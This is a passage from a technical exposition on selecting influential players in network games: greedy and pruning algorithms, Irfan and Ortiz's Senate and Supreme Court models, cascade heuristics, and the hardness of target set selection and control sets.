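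A final pruning step corrects this, here by dropping C. It goes through the chosen players and drops anyone whose removal still leaves the target as the only matching equilibrium.

In the minority version of the five-player game, the number of players chosen can depend on how the algorithm breaks a tie. Suppose the target is the equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 adopt and players 3, 4 and 5 abstain. Each player rules out 10 of the 19 undesired equilibria, so the algorithm may start with any of them. If it starts with player 3, it then chooses players 4 and 5, which gives the smallest possible set. If it starts with player 1, it chooses player 2 next, because player 2 rules out six of the nine remaining equilibria, while players 3, 4 and 5 would each rule out four. This leaves the three equilibria in which players 1 and 2 adopt together with one other player. Ruling these out takes players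 3, 4 and 5, so the algorithm chooses all five players. Pruning then removes players 1 and 2.

Pruning doesn't always reduce the greedy algorithm's choice to the smallest set. Suppose players A and B each rule out a different half of 14 undesired equilibria, so A and B together are enough. Player C rules out four from each half, player D two others from each half, and player E the last one from each half. The greedy algorithm takes C (eight equilibria against seven for A or B), then D (four against three), then E (two against one). Pruning removes none of these three because each rules out equilibria that the other two don't. In larger examples of the same kind, two players are still enough, but the greedy algorithm takes one more player each time the number of undesired equilibria roughly doubles, and it takes ten when there are 2,046. The ratio between the greedy set's size and the smallest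 set's size can therefore grow logarithmically with the number of undesired equilibria, as the guarantee allows.

### Results for random games

In experiments with random 25-player games, Irfan and Ortiz found that the greedy algorithm did far better than its guarantee. For each mix of positive and negative influence factors, they compared the greedy set with the smallest possible set in up to 100 games.

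| Chance that a factor is negative | Average number of equilibria | Average greedy size | Average smallest size | Greedy set is smallest | Within one player | Within two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 14.4 | 2.47 | 2.09 | 66% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | 195 | 4.72 | 3.95 | 37% | 87% | 99% |

When all the factors were negative, the greedy set was the smallest possible in 37% of games, within one player of the smallest in 87%, and within two in 99%. With 195 equilibria and a smallest set of four, the guarantee would have allowed the greedy set to include all 25 players.

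### The selected justices

In the game that Irfan and Ortiz learned for the Supreme Court of 1994 to 2004, two justices are enough to single out a unanimous yes. One must be Scalia or Thomas, and the other must be Breyer, Souter, Ginsburg or Stevens. Any one of the last four is enough to single out the most common split, in which those four dissent.

If a no from Stevens is enough to identify the 5–4 split, Stevens must vote yes in every other equilibrium, and so must Breyer, Souter and Ginsburg. A yes from any of them therefore rules out only the 5–4 split. Since adding a yes from either Scalia or Thomas then singles out the unanimous yes, both must vote no in every equilibrium except the 5–4 split and the unanimous yes. One of these is a 7–2 ruling in which only Scalia and Thomas dissent. The pair identifies the unanimous yes because it includes one member from each of the two groups that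 dissent in the learned game.

### The selected senators

For the Senate, the desired equilibrium was again every senator voting yes. The greedy algorithm chose five senators for the 101st Congress, six for the 110th and ten for the 112th.

| Congress | Senators chosen |
|---|---|
| 101st | Rockefeller, Sarbanes (Democrats); Thurmond, Symms, Dole (Republicans) |
| 110th | Kerry, Rockefeller, Lautenberg (Democrats); Bennett, Sessions, Enzi (Republicans) |
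| 112th | Reid, Inouye, Hagan, Reed (Democrats); Sanders (independent); Johnson of Wisconsin, Collins, Crapo, DeMint, Barrasso (Republicans) |

Irfan and Ortiz verified that five is the smallest possible number for the 101st Congress, so none of the 3.9 million groups of four senators is enough. None of the five is among the senators with the most links. They report no such check for the other two Congresses. The guarantee helps little there, since ln 310,608 is about 12.6. The greedy set for the 110th Congress could therefore be up to 13.6 times as large as the smallest one, so finding a set of six shows only that the smallest set has at least one member. For the 101st Congress, under the guarantee, the greedy set could have had as many as 64 senators.

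Which senators are chosen is less informative than how many. Several senators often rule out the same number of equilibria, and Irfan and Ortiz track every way of breaking these ties, so they get many different sets of six for the 110th Congress. The choice of senators also depends on the target equilibrium. To single out the equilibrium in which everyone in the 112th Congress votes no, the algorithm again chose ten senators, but only Reed, Crapo and DeMint were also among the earlier ten.

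All three groups include members of both parties. Phillips, Irfan and Ostertag-Hill (2021), in *Spheres of legislation*, learned separate Senate games for different subjects, such as security and public finance. They argue that selecting senators through equilibria brings out bipartisan groupings that centrality measures, which rank players by their position in the network, miss. However, the definition of a singling-out set already favours such groupings. When the target is a unanimous yes, including a senator in the set rules out exactly the equilibria in which that senator votes no. If the game has one equilibrium in which every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, and another in which these votes are reversed, the set must include at least one senator from each party, whether or not any senator can persuade others.

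Irfan and Ortiz regard the increase from six senators to ten as consistent with Congress's growing polarization, because bringing everyone to a consensus now takes a broader group. But if each party always voted as a bloc, two senators would be enough, one from each party, just as the network of two triangles needs only one player from each triangle. A set of ten suggests many smaller groups that can break away separately, rather than a split between two unified parties.

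The size of the set also depends on whether the model accounts for differences between bills. Irfan and Gordon (2018), in *The Power of Context in Networks*, studied the 114th Senate. Their linear influence game had 287,400 equilibria, and the greedy algorithm chose nine senators. They then added a term to each senator's payoff that depends on the senator's ideology and on how liberal or conservative the bill is, which in effect changes the thresholds from bill to bill. For the same senators and a bill near the political centre, the new model had only 3,242 equilibria, and the algorithm chose only four senators, for example Carper, Schumer, Peters and Cruz.

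The Senate passed a bill to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline by 62 to 36. For this bill, Irfan and Gordon's model has a single equilibrium, which matches 91 of the actual votes. A unanimous yes is therefore not an equilibrium, so no group of senators can single it out.

### Breaking a filibuster

Senate leaders rarely need everyone to vote yes. A more common problem is the filibuster, in which a senator delays a bill by holding the floor. Ending one takes at least 60 votes, a procedure called cloture. Irfan and Ortiz therefore looked for a small group of senators whose yes votes occur together only in equilibria with at least 60 yes votes. In the game for the 110th Congress, 15,595 of the 310,608 equilibria have that many. They also required a majority of one party to vote yes, which leaves 15,288 of these equilibria if that party is the Democrats and 10,029 if it is the Republicans.

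The group must now rule out every unwanted equilibrium while keeping as many of the wanted ones as possible, so that it can be part of many different majorities. Each additional yes vote helps rule out unwanted equilibria, but it also rules out any wanted equilibria in which that senator votes no.

If a wanted equilibrium exists, the senators who vote yes in it form a group that works. Any equilibrium in which they all vote yes has at least as many yes votes, both in the chamber and within the party, so it is also wanted. Finding a small group that keeps many wanted equilibria is much harder.

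Irfan and Ortiz adapted the greedy algorithm by counting only the unwanted equilibria. At each step, it adds the senator whose yes vote leaves the fewest of them, and it ends with a pruning step. It does not count the wanted equilibria it loses, so it does not guarantee how many remain. Suppose one senator's yes vote rules out all ten unwanted equilibria but also 95 of the 100 wanted ones, while two other senators' yes votes together rule out the same ten and only 20 wanted ones. The algorithm picks the first senator and stops, which leaves five wanted equilibria instead of 80.

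| Aim | Wanted equilibria | Kept by the greedy group | Kept by the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloture with most Democrats in favour | 15,288 | 1,500 | 1,728 |
| Cloture with most Republicans in favour | 10,029 | 40 | 138 |

For the Democrats, an exhaustive search found that the best group was Craig, Dole and either Brown or Kerry. The greedy group of Roberts, Graham and either Brown or Kerry kept 87% as many desired equilibria. For the Republicans, the greedy group of Bennett, Gregg and either Brown or Kerry kept only 29% as many as the best group of Bennett, Conrad and Sessions. Even the best groups are compatible with only about 11% of the possible majorities for the Democrats and 1.4% for the Republicans.

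The problem closely resembles red-blue set cover, in which one must cover every blue element and as few red ones as possible. The unwanted equilibria are the blue elements, the wanted ones are the red elements, and each senator covers the equilibria in which they vote no. *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (2023) gives a method that keeps the number of red elements covered within a certain multiple of the minimum. Such a guarantee would be of little use here because the best group for the Democrats already loses 13,560 of the 15,288 wanted equilibria, so a method that could lose 13% more than the minimum might keep none.

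Irfan and Ortiz also asked which senators' no votes could identify a successful filibuster. Here the greedy algorithm found a best possible group, the Republicans McCain, McConnell, Coburn and Hutchison. If all four vote no, 9,681 equilibria remain, and none of them leads to cloture with most Democrats in favour. Irfan and Ortiz count 295,320 such blocked outcomes in total and describe them as votes in which most Democrats vote yes but the yes votes fall short of 60. However, 295,320 is the number of all equilibria outside the Democrats' 15,288, so it seems to include outcomes in which most Democrats vote no.

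Irfan and Ortiz suggest a less strict measure for the gang of six in the debt-ceiling dispute. Among the equilibria in which all six vote yes, an analyst could calculate the share with at least 60 yes votes. This takes only two counts and can show that a group makes cloture likely even if the group does not rule out every other outcome.

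## Applying the cascade heuristic to a game

Before choosing influential senators, Irfan and Ortiz had to find the game's equilibria, which took about seven hours for the 110th Congress. The greedy rule for cascade models only needs a way to work out who follows when someone adopts, so it can run without a list of equilibria. In a game, players' best responses can provide this. Irfan and Ortiz adapted the rule to linear influence games, partly out of curiosity and partly because others had suggested it. They describe the results as preliminary.

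### The procedure

The adapted rule is a heuristic with no proven guarantee. It starts with every player at −1 and uses the same influence factors and thresholds as the equilibrium method, but it works only when the goal is to get as many players as possible to +1.

1. Force one player to +1, let the unforced players revise their actions until none of them wants to switch, and count the players at +1. Do this separately for each candidate.
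2. Choose the candidate who adds the most adopters, and hold that player at +1 from then on.
3. Repeat until everyone plays +1.
4. Try removing each chosen player, and drop any who turn out not to be needed.

Unlike in a standard cascade, an unforced player who has switched to +1 can switch back.

In the network of two triangles joined by a link between players 3 and 4, suppose tied players keep their current action. Forcing any single player makes no one else switch, so the first pick is arbitrary, say player 1. The best second pick is player 4, because player 3 then has two neighbours at +1 and switches, and player 2 follows. Forcing player 5 then makes player 6 switch, which puts everyone at +1. None of the three forced players can be dropped. Two players are enough to single out this equilibrium, but the heuristic needs three because it has to make the other players switch to +1.

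To choose a given number of senators, the heuristic uses as many trial runs as the equilibrium method uses counts, excluding the final step. But simulating best responses is usually much easier than counting equilibria.

### Why the cascade guarantee no longer applies

Negative influence can break both conditions of the 63% guarantee. The spread function may not be monotone, because an extra seed can make others less likely to join, and it may not have diminishing returns either. Suppose a senator has a 1/2 chance of voting yes if a mentor does, but no chance if either of two rivals also votes yes. If the mentor is already a seed, adding one rival gains that rival's vote but loses the senator's expected half vote, for a net gain of 1/2. Adding the second rival gains a full vote, because the senator's chance of voting yes is already zero.

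Some models allow negative influence without this problem. In *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (2024), opinions are numbers that respond in proportion to one another, and the total final opinion is a weighted sum of the initial ones. Changing one initial opinion therefore has the same effect on the total regardless of any other changes. In a linear influence game, by contrast, a small change in influence can either leave a player's action unchanged or flip it.

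Reversals can also break the guarantee, even without negative influence. *Influence Maximization in Temporal Networks with Persistent and Reactive Behaviors* (2024) gives an example in which an extra seed reduces the total spread by activating a node too early, so that the node becomes inactive again before it can pass the behaviour on. But in *A Generalisation of Voter Model* (2024), where nodes pick whom to copy in each round, the expected number of adopters at a given time is monotone and submodular. Once the picks are fixed in advance, each node's final state can be traced back along a fixed sequence of nodes, so choosing seeds becomes a coverage problem. Best responses with fixed thresholds can't be traced back this way, because a player may need several neighbours to act together.

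Irfan and Ortiz know of no submodular spread function for their games. The obvious candidate, the number of adopters once players' best responses settle, may not be well defined, since they may never settle or may settle differently depending on who moves first. Fixed thresholds can also prevent diminishing returns, even when all influence is positive.

### The Senate comparison

The heuristic and the equilibrium method each chose six senators to get a unanimous yes in the 110th Senate. Most of the senators were in both groups, and the methods chose some of them at the same step. Two random groups of six from a hundred senators would share fewer than one member on average.

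One likely reason for the overlap is that both methods favour senators who are hard to persuade. A senator who votes yes only when nearly everyone else does will vote no in most other equilibria, so a yes from that senator rules out many of them. The heuristic may also have to force such a senator to vote yes, because few combinations of other votes would lead to that vote.

The methods still give different answers. Irfan and Ortiz checked every set of six that the equilibrium method could produce under different ways of breaking ties, and the heuristic could produce none of them. But adding Senator Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, to any of these sets gives one that the heuristic could produce.

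Alexander may be needed to reach the unanimous yes, even though the original six senators already single it out. The heuristic's final step may check whether best responses still lead to a unanimous yes without each senator. If so, keeping Alexander implies that forcing the other six is not enough when everyone starts by voting no.

Irfan and Ortiz leave open exactly how the two methods are connected. They also doubt that comparing such different approaches is scientifically meaningful. The comparison covers one goal in one learned game, so it cannot show how often the methods would agree elsewhere.

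### The filibuster runs

In their filibuster runs, Irfan and Ortiz tried each senator alone, then every group of two, three and four, rather than choosing senators greedily. Each time, they forced the chosen senators to vote yes and let the others revise their votes.

No group of up to three senators reached 60 votes. Of all groups of four, only 1,189, or about one in 3,300, did so with most Democrats in favour. In 536 of these, a forced senator would rather have voted no. The other 653 led to an equilibrium.

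The equilibrium method had found groups of three for the same aim, such as Craig, Dole and Brown. Every equilibrium in which these three vote yes has at least 60 yes votes. Yet forcing them to vote yes left the Senate short of 60, as did forcing any other group of three. At least one of them must have preferred to vote no when play settled, because otherwise the result would have been an equilibrium with all three voting yes, and therefore at least 60 yes votes.

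In these runs, a greedy rule that scored groups only by whether they reached 60 votes would have given every candidate a score of zero for the first three picks. Counting yes votes helps the rule distinguish between candidates, but the senators who add the most votes early might not belong to a group that reaches 60.

### How the procedure can fail

**Play may never settle.** Vanelli and colleagues describe a game with eight players, seven of whom have only positive influence on one another. The game has two equilibria, and in each, these seven players all choose the same action. But if players 1, 2 and 3 start with one action and players 5, 6 and 7 start with the other, none of these six ever switches, while players 4 and 8 keep switching forever. A simulation started this way never reaches a final count of adopters.

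Cycling can also result from how the simulation times players' revisions. Two players who want to match each other, one at +1 and the other at −1, will swap actions forever if they always revise at the same time. If they revise one at a time, the first to move matches the other and neither changes again.

**The result may depend on the order of moves.** Suppose an analyst forces a party leader to vote yes. Senators A and B are rivals, and each wants to vote yes if the leader does and the other does not. Ten senators copy A, and nobody copies B. If A moves first, B stays at no and there are 12 yes votes. If B moves first, A stays at no and there are two. The heuristic could therefore rank the leader first or last depending on an arbitrary choice in the simulation.

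*Threshold cascade dynamics on signed random networks* (2022) found the same problem in simulated cascades. In its model, a node adopts only if enough of its positive neighbours have adopted and none of its negative neighbours has. When the network has negative links, the final set of adopters depends on the order in which nodes adopt, even if the seeds are the same.

**Forced players may not want to stay at +1.** The simulation does not show this because it never lets them revise their choice. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) points out that seeds free to follow their own best responses may switch back, so the adoption they started may not last. This could not happen in the Senate comparison, where the final unanimous yes is an equilibrium, but it was a risk in the 536 unstable filibuster runs.

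**Sometimes no candidate adds any followers.** In the five-player majority game, if tied players keep their current action, nobody follows until the third player is forced. All candidates therefore have the same score for the first two picks, and the greedy rule has no basis for choosing among them.

An arbitrary first pick does no harm in this game because the players are interchangeable, but when there are several groups it can lead to fewer adopters. Suppose there are ten separate committees like this one, and the analyst can force ten players. Because no candidate ever brings in anyone else, the greedy rule might force one player in each committee and end up with ten adopters. Forcing three players in each of three committees, and one in a fourth, would give 16.

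### Other ways to score candidates

The five-player game gives no early signal because everyone starts at −1 and nobody switches until the influence on them crosses a threshold. *Influence maximization in Boolean networks* (Parmer, Rocha and Radicchi, 2022) avoids this by randomly choosing the starting states of the nodes it doesn't hold fixed. It studies models of gene regulation, in which genes turn each other on and off. Its greedy algorithm holds chosen genes on or off, adding at each step the gene that most reduces uncertainty about the network's long-run behaviour. To save computation, the algorithm tracks each gene's probability of being on and ignores correlations between genes.

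The algorithm could steer about 65% of the gene networks they analysed to a target long-run pattern by holding fewer than 20% of the genes fixed. The results agreed very well with those of a method by Borriello and Daniels, which looks for genes whose states distinguish the target pattern from the network's other long-run patterns. That method closely resembles the search for a singling-out set, so the agreement is similar to what Irfan and Ortiz saw in the Senate, but it covers many networks. However, gene networks are not games, and the rules for individual genes may differ greatly from best responses to weighted sums.

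Randomness in the players' choices can also provide a signal. In an Ising network, a model from physics, every joint action has some probability, and joint actions that fit the influences between players are more likely. *Maximizing Activity in Ising Networks via the TAP Approximation* (2018) shows that the greedy rule keeps its 63% guarantee for total activity in such a network if no influence is negative and no player initially leans towards −1. Without these conditions, the greedy choice can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

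The table shows the expected number of adopters in the five-player majority game, including the forced players. In the first two columns of results, players revise one at a time and keep their current action if tied. The last column assumes that each additional pair of players who agree doubles the probability of a joint action.

| Players forced to +1 | Others start at −1 | Others start at random | Random choices, long-run average |
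|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.94 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the others start at −1, the third forced player adds three adopters after the first two added only themselves. In the other two columns, the first forced player has the largest effect and each later one adds less. But these scores measure different things. A high average from random starting points is little help in predicting the vote of a committee whose members all currently intend to vote no. A long-run average is also of little use if the vote takes place before random changes have had time to move the group from one consensus to the other.

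Negative influence is also hard to handle in these models. *Optimally Influencing Complex Ising Systems* (2016) allows negative influence and gives an algorithm for distributing outside pressure among the players. In general, the algorithm finds only a local maximum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. It is guaranteed to find the best solution only when there is no negative influence and no player initially leans towards −1, conditions similar to those for the greedy guarantee.

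*Top-K Influential Nodes in Social Networks* (2018) also relies on additional assumptions to prove a guarantee for greedy selection in a game-theoretic model. In its experiments, a faster version of the greedy rule matched the original's spread and did better than choosing nodes by number of links or by PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important nodes. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) discusses paying selected players to switch. One heuristic for choosing them, IPRO, uses a potential function and is defined only for certain networks of players who want to coordinate. In 2026, Cao and colleagues wrote that general, systematic methods for analysing games that mix complements and substitutes were still lacking.

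### Checking the heuristic's output

An analyst can first check whether play could cycle. Results by Vanelli and colleagues imply that play eventually settles in games of complements, games with symmetric influence, and games between two hostile camps that can be relabelled as games of complements. This assumes that players revise one at a time in random order and that indifferent players keep their current action. Forcing some players' actions does not affect these conditions. In other games, the simulation needs a limit on the number of moves, and the analyst should report runs that reach it as unsettled instead of counting the players at +1.

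The next check is to rerun the final set from the beginning. During selection, each new pick starts from the state that earlier picks produced, so when some influence is negative, forcing the whole set at once can lead to a different result. The analyst should repeat the run many times with different random orders and report how often it reaches the goal. If the influence factors and thresholds are estimates, it also helps to vary them slightly, because a nearly tied player may switch under one set of values but not another.

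Once play settles, the analyst can calculate the total influence f_i on each forced player. If f_i is negative for any of them, that player would rather choose −1, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. The analyst can then release the forced players and continue the simulation to see how much of the adoption survives. If f_i is zero or positive for all of them, the outcome is an equilibrium, but the set may not single it out. To check, the analyst has to count the equilibria in which all of these players choose +1.

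It also helps to record how many adopters each pick added beyond the forced player. If several picks in a row added none, their order was arbitrary, and breaking ties differently might give a smaller set. The analyst can then test candidates in pairs or larger groups. A hundred senators form only 4,950 pairs, and Irfan and Ortiz tested all 3.9 million groups of four.

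## Games in which players reinforce each other

Network games most resemble cascade models when they are games of strategic complements, which have no negative influence factors. The greedy rule can still fail in these games when the thresholds are known.

### Best responses and the least equilibrium

Suppose an analyst holds the players in a set S at +1, starts the free players at −1, and lets those who strictly prefer +1 switch one at a time until nobody else wants to. Players who switch never switch back, so the free players end in an equilibrium among themselves.

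The equilibrium reached this way is also the free players' least equilibrium. Suppose some of the players who switched are at −1 in another equilibrium z. When the first of them switched, that player strictly preferred +1, and everyone then at +1 is also at +1 in z. Because players reinforce each other, that player strictly prefers +1 in z too, so z cannot be an equilibrium. Everyone who switches is therefore at +1 in every equilibrium of the free players. This argument works for any order of moves, so every order leads to the same equilibrium.

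A threshold cascade follows the same steps. Let W_i be the sum of all the influence factors on player i, and let a be the part of it that comes from players at +1. The others contribute −(W_i − a), so the weighted sum of actions is 2a − W_i, and player i strictly prefers +1 when

a/W_i > θ_i, where θ_i = (W_i + b_i)/(2W_i)

θ_i is the player's threshold as a share of the total influence on that player. It is 1/2 in a majority game, where b_i is zero. Except when influence exactly equals the threshold, players follow the adoption rule of the linear threshold model, so simulating a cascade from the seeds S computes the least equilibrium given S without listing the equilibria.

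What the simulation tests depends on how it treats ties. If tied players switch to +1, everyone ends at +1 exactly when S is a sufficient control set. If tied players stay at −1, everyone ends at +1 exactly when S is a forcing set, because if the least equilibrium has everyone at +1, there can be no other. Both checks are fast. Como and colleagues show that each takes at most (n − s)(n − s + 1)/2 best-response calculations for a set of s players out of n, which is 4,560 for five senators out of a hundred.

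### Why the greedy rule fails when thresholds are known

It is easy to check a given set of forced players, but not to choose one. In the five-player majority game with ties broken towards +1, forcing one player adds one adopter, and forcing a second adds four because the other three players then adopt too. Since the second player adds more than the first, the number of adopters is not submodular, and the proof of the 63% guarantee does not apply.

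Extending the noticeboard example shows how far the greedy rule can fall short. Suppose each of the six residents acts after seeing one notice, and a thousand other people will act only if all six residents do. The greedy rule's two boards still reach only five residents, so none of the thousand act. Boards B and C together would reach all six, so everyone would act.

Kempe and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a spread within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, for any ε above zero. Any choice of seeds is within a factor of n, because it reaches at least one node and the best reaches at most n, so the result rules out even a slightly better guarantee. They add that the problem is no easier when every threshold is 1/2. *On Approximating Target Set Selection* (Charikar, Naamad and Wirth, 2016) proves the same limit for networks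 in which every link carries influence in both directions. *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2017) points out that the worst-case guarantee is 1 − 1/e if influence is submodular and that the n^(1−ε) limit applies otherwise, with little in between.

### The smallest set that converts everyone

An analyst who wants full adoption must instead find the smallest sufficient control set. Como and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game of strategic complements has a sufficient control set of at most s players is NP-complete, even for majority games. Their proof again starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a list can be satisfied together, where each clause offers three conditions and needs at least one to hold.

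Each variable in the puzzle becomes a pair of linked players, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause becomes a player linked to the three players that match its conditions and to a single helper player. A clause player therefore has four neighbours, and it switches once the helper and at least one matching player are at +1, because that makes a tie. The remaining players are followers with one neighbour each. Enough of them are included to stop a "true" or "false" player from switching until its partner and all its clause players have switched, and to stop the helper from ever switching first.

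With s − 1 variables, any control set needs at least s players: one from each pair or that pair's followers, and the helper or one of its followers. A set of exactly s players can be enough only if some assignment of "true" or "false" to the variables satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding the smallest control set would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Computer scientists call this problem target set selection for cascades with known thresholds. Ning Chen proved that even finding a set close to the smallest size is hard. Charikar and colleagues state the limit as a factor of 2 raised to the power (log n)^(1−ε), which grows faster than any power of log n. The limit applies even if every node needs just two adopting neighbours. Chen's result also covers majority thresholds, and so the majority game. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a logarithmic guarantee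 like the one for hitting sets.

The true limit may be much worse. Charikar and colleagues show that if a conjecture about hidden dense groups in random networks is correct, no efficient method can come within a factor of n^(1/2−ε). *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations* (Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues, 2014) considers methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network but may be extremely long when the smallest set is large. Under another standard conjecture, these methods cannot guarantee any factor that depends only on the size of the smallest set, even with majority thresholds.

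Charikar and colleagues do better when adoption must be complete within a fixed number of rounds. Adding one seed may win no further adopters until several others are in place, so their algorithm measures progress by "hunger", the total number of additional adopting neighbours that the remaining nodes need. In the five-player majority game with a one-round limit and ties broken towards +1, each player needs two adopting neighbours, so hunger starts at 10. Forcing the first player reduces it to 4, which counts as progress even though nobody else has adopted yet, and forcing the second reduces it to 0. When all thresholds are equal, the algorithm's guarantee for r rounds is a factor of about n^(1−1/r), ignoring logarithms. This is about √n for two rounds and weakens quickly as more rounds are allowed.

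### How random thresholds restore the guarantee

Kempe and colleagues avoid these limits by treating the thresholds as unknown. If each player's θ_i is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then b_i is uniform between −W_i and W_i. For any draw, a cascade from S ends at the least equilibrium given S, so the expected number of adopters in that equilibrium equals the expected spread in a linear threshold model where player j's weight on player i is w_ji/W_i. The live-edge proof therefore applies, and the greedy rule keeps its guarantee of 1 − 1/e, apart from a small loss if it estimates the spread by simulation. Ties no longer matter because they have probability zero.

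But random thresholds are not enough by themselves. Suppose the thresholds in the five-player game are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One forced player supplies a quarter of the influence on each of the others, which is never enough to make them switch. Two supply half, so each of the other three switches with probability 1/2, and if any of them does, the rest follow. The expected total is then 2 + 3 × 7/8, or about 4.63. The table compares this case with known thresholds and with thresholds drawn from the full range.

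| Players forced | All thresholds 1/2, ties towards +1 | Random, 0.4 to 0.6 | Random, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.88 |

Only the last column has diminishing returns. This depends on the thresholds being uniformly distributed over the whole range, so that each additional unit of influence raises a player's chance of adopting by the same amount. Mossel and Roch's theorem still requires independent thresholds, but it allows lower ones to be more common than higher ones, since additional influence then matters less and less. The theorem's condition fails if most people wait until about half of their neighbours have adopted, because the first few adopters then have little effect and the next few have a large one.

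The guarantee also applies to an average over many possible games. In the five-player majority game, an analyst who relies on it expects 3.22 adopters from forcing one player, but only one player adopts. The guarantee also assumes that everyone else starts at −1. Everyone playing +1 is an equilibrium for every draw of the thresholds, so a group that always settled on its highest equilibrium would need no forcing. Only the analyst has to be uncertain about the thresholds, since players who respond to actions they can see don't need to know one another's thresholds.

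### Groups that resist

When thresholds are known, the network's structure can still show where forced players are needed. Como and colleagues build on the idea of a cohesive group, which the economist Stephen Morris used in 2000 to study contagion. A group of players is α-cohesive if every member receives at least a share α of its total influence from inside the group. When all influence factors are equal, a member's share is the fraction of its neighbours who belong to the group.

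Suppose all players have the same threshold θ. In a group that is more than (1 − θ)-cohesive, no member will be the first to switch, because each gets less than θ of its influence from outside the group. If tied players switch and a run still stops before everyone reaches +1, the players left at −1 form such a group, because each gets less than θ of its influence from players at +1. A set is therefore a sufficient control set exactly when the free players contain no group that is more than (1 − θ)-cohesive.

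In the network of two triangles joined by a link, each triangle is 2/3-cohesive, because player 3 and player 4 each have two of their three neighbours inside their own triangle. With thresholds of 1/2, a cascade cannot spread into either triangle from outside, so each needs a forced player. The condition explains why a cascade stops, but using it to check a set requires looking at every possible group of free players. Running the cascade gives the same answer much faster.

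Changing the payoffs can stop a group from holding out. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) considers a game in which matching a neighbour gives a payoff of 1 if both choose −1 and 1 + α if both choose +1. A group can hold out at −1 if each member receives at least a share (1 + α)/(2 + α) of its influence from inside the group. This share is 1/2 when α is 0 and 2/3 when α is 1. If α is above 1, neither triangle is cohesive enough to hold out, and forcing any one player in the network to choose +1 leads all the others to choose it too. A new technology more than twice as valuable as the old one would therefore need one forced adopter here instead of two.

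In a majority game on a network with equal, two-way links, a control set never needs more than half of the players. *Controlling network coordination games* (Durand, Como and Fagnani, 2019) proves this using the minority game on the same network, which always has an equilibrium because influence is symmetric. In that equilibrium, each player at −1 has at least as many neighbours at +1 as at −1. If the players at +1 are then held there in the majority game, all the others are willing to switch to +1 immediately. The players at −1 would work equally well as the control set, so the smaller of the two groups, which contains at most half of the players, is enough.

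How far below half the number can go depends on the network. Como and colleagues work out several majority games:

- If everyone is linked to everyone else, the smallest control set has half the players, rounded down.
- In a single line or ring, one player is enough.
- In a tree, it is enough to hold every player who has a neighbour with no other links.
- In a square grid with k players on each side, the k players on a diagonal are enough. Each player next to the diagonal has two neighbours on it and at most two elsewhere, so that layer can switch, and then the next one.

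The diagonal is not always the smallest possible set for a square grid, although it has been described that way. In a three-by-three grid, the middle players of two opposite sides are enough. Each corner player has two neighbours, one of whom is in this pair, so all four corners switch, and the other three players follow. The diagonal still illustrates the main difference between sparse and dense networks. It has 10 players in a grid of 100 and 100 in a grid of 10,000, whereas a fully linked network of 10,000 players needs 5,000.

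### Choosing the players with the highest thresholds

The problem also becomes easy when everyone influences everyone else equally, even if thresholds differ. Number the players from the lowest threshold, θ_1, to the highest, θ_n. The size of the smallest sufficient control set is

M = the largest value of (n − 1)θ_j − (j − 1) over all players j, rounded up, or zero if that is negative

and the M players with the highest thresholds form such a set. The free players switch in order of their thresholds. When it is player j's turn, the j − 1 players with lower thresholds and the M held players are at +1, and together they must make up at least a share θ_j of the other n − 1 players.

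Como and colleagues give the size as n times the largest gap between z and F(z), rounded up, where F(z) is the share of players with thresholds of at most z. This formula multiplies thresholds by n instead of n − 1, as if players counted themselves among their neighbours, so its result can be one too high. In the five-player majority game, it gives three, but two players are enough.

Suppose five players have thresholds 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, and a player exactly at its threshold chooses +1. If nobody is forced, the two players with threshold 0 choose +1. The third then sees two of the other four at +1, which meets its threshold of 0.5. The last two each see three of the other four at +1, or 0.75, which is just below 0.8, so only three players choose +1.

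The largest value in the formula is 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2, which rounds up to one forced player. Forcing a player with threshold 0.8 raises the number at +1 to four, and the other player with threshold 0.8 then adopts too. Forcing the player with threshold 0.5 changes nothing, because that player would have adopted anyway. All five players have the same position in the network, so they would all tie in a ranking by number of links or any other measure of position.

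The rule has the same logic as Heal and Kunreuther's game in which only the most reluctant of ten players could tip the rest. In some games, however, other players can also tip the rest. In the version of Granovetter's crowd that stops at a single rioter, forcing any one of the other 99 people to join is enough, because two rioters bring in those with threshold 2, and everyone else follows in turn.

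### Searching backwards from full adoption

For networks without such a structure, Como and colleagues propose starting with the set of all players, which is always a sufficient control set, and using a random search to try to shrink it.

1. Put every player at +1.
2. Pick a player at random. If that player would strictly prefer −1 given the others' current actions, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, move the player to −1 if it is at +1. If it is at −1, move it to +1 with a small probability ε.
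4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep the smallest set of players at +1 found so far.

The players at +1 always form a sufficient control set. A player leaves the set only if +1 would be its best response to the players who remain, so reversing these departures gives a sequence of best responses that leads to full adoption. Adding a player to a sufficient control set keeps it sufficient.

The occasional moves back to +1 prevent the search from getting stuck. In the majority game on a ring of four, a search that only removes players may remove players 2 and 4 first. Players 1 and 3 then each have two neighbours at −1, so the search can remove neither, although one player alone would be enough. Moving player 2 back to +1 lets the search remove player 3 and then player 2 again.

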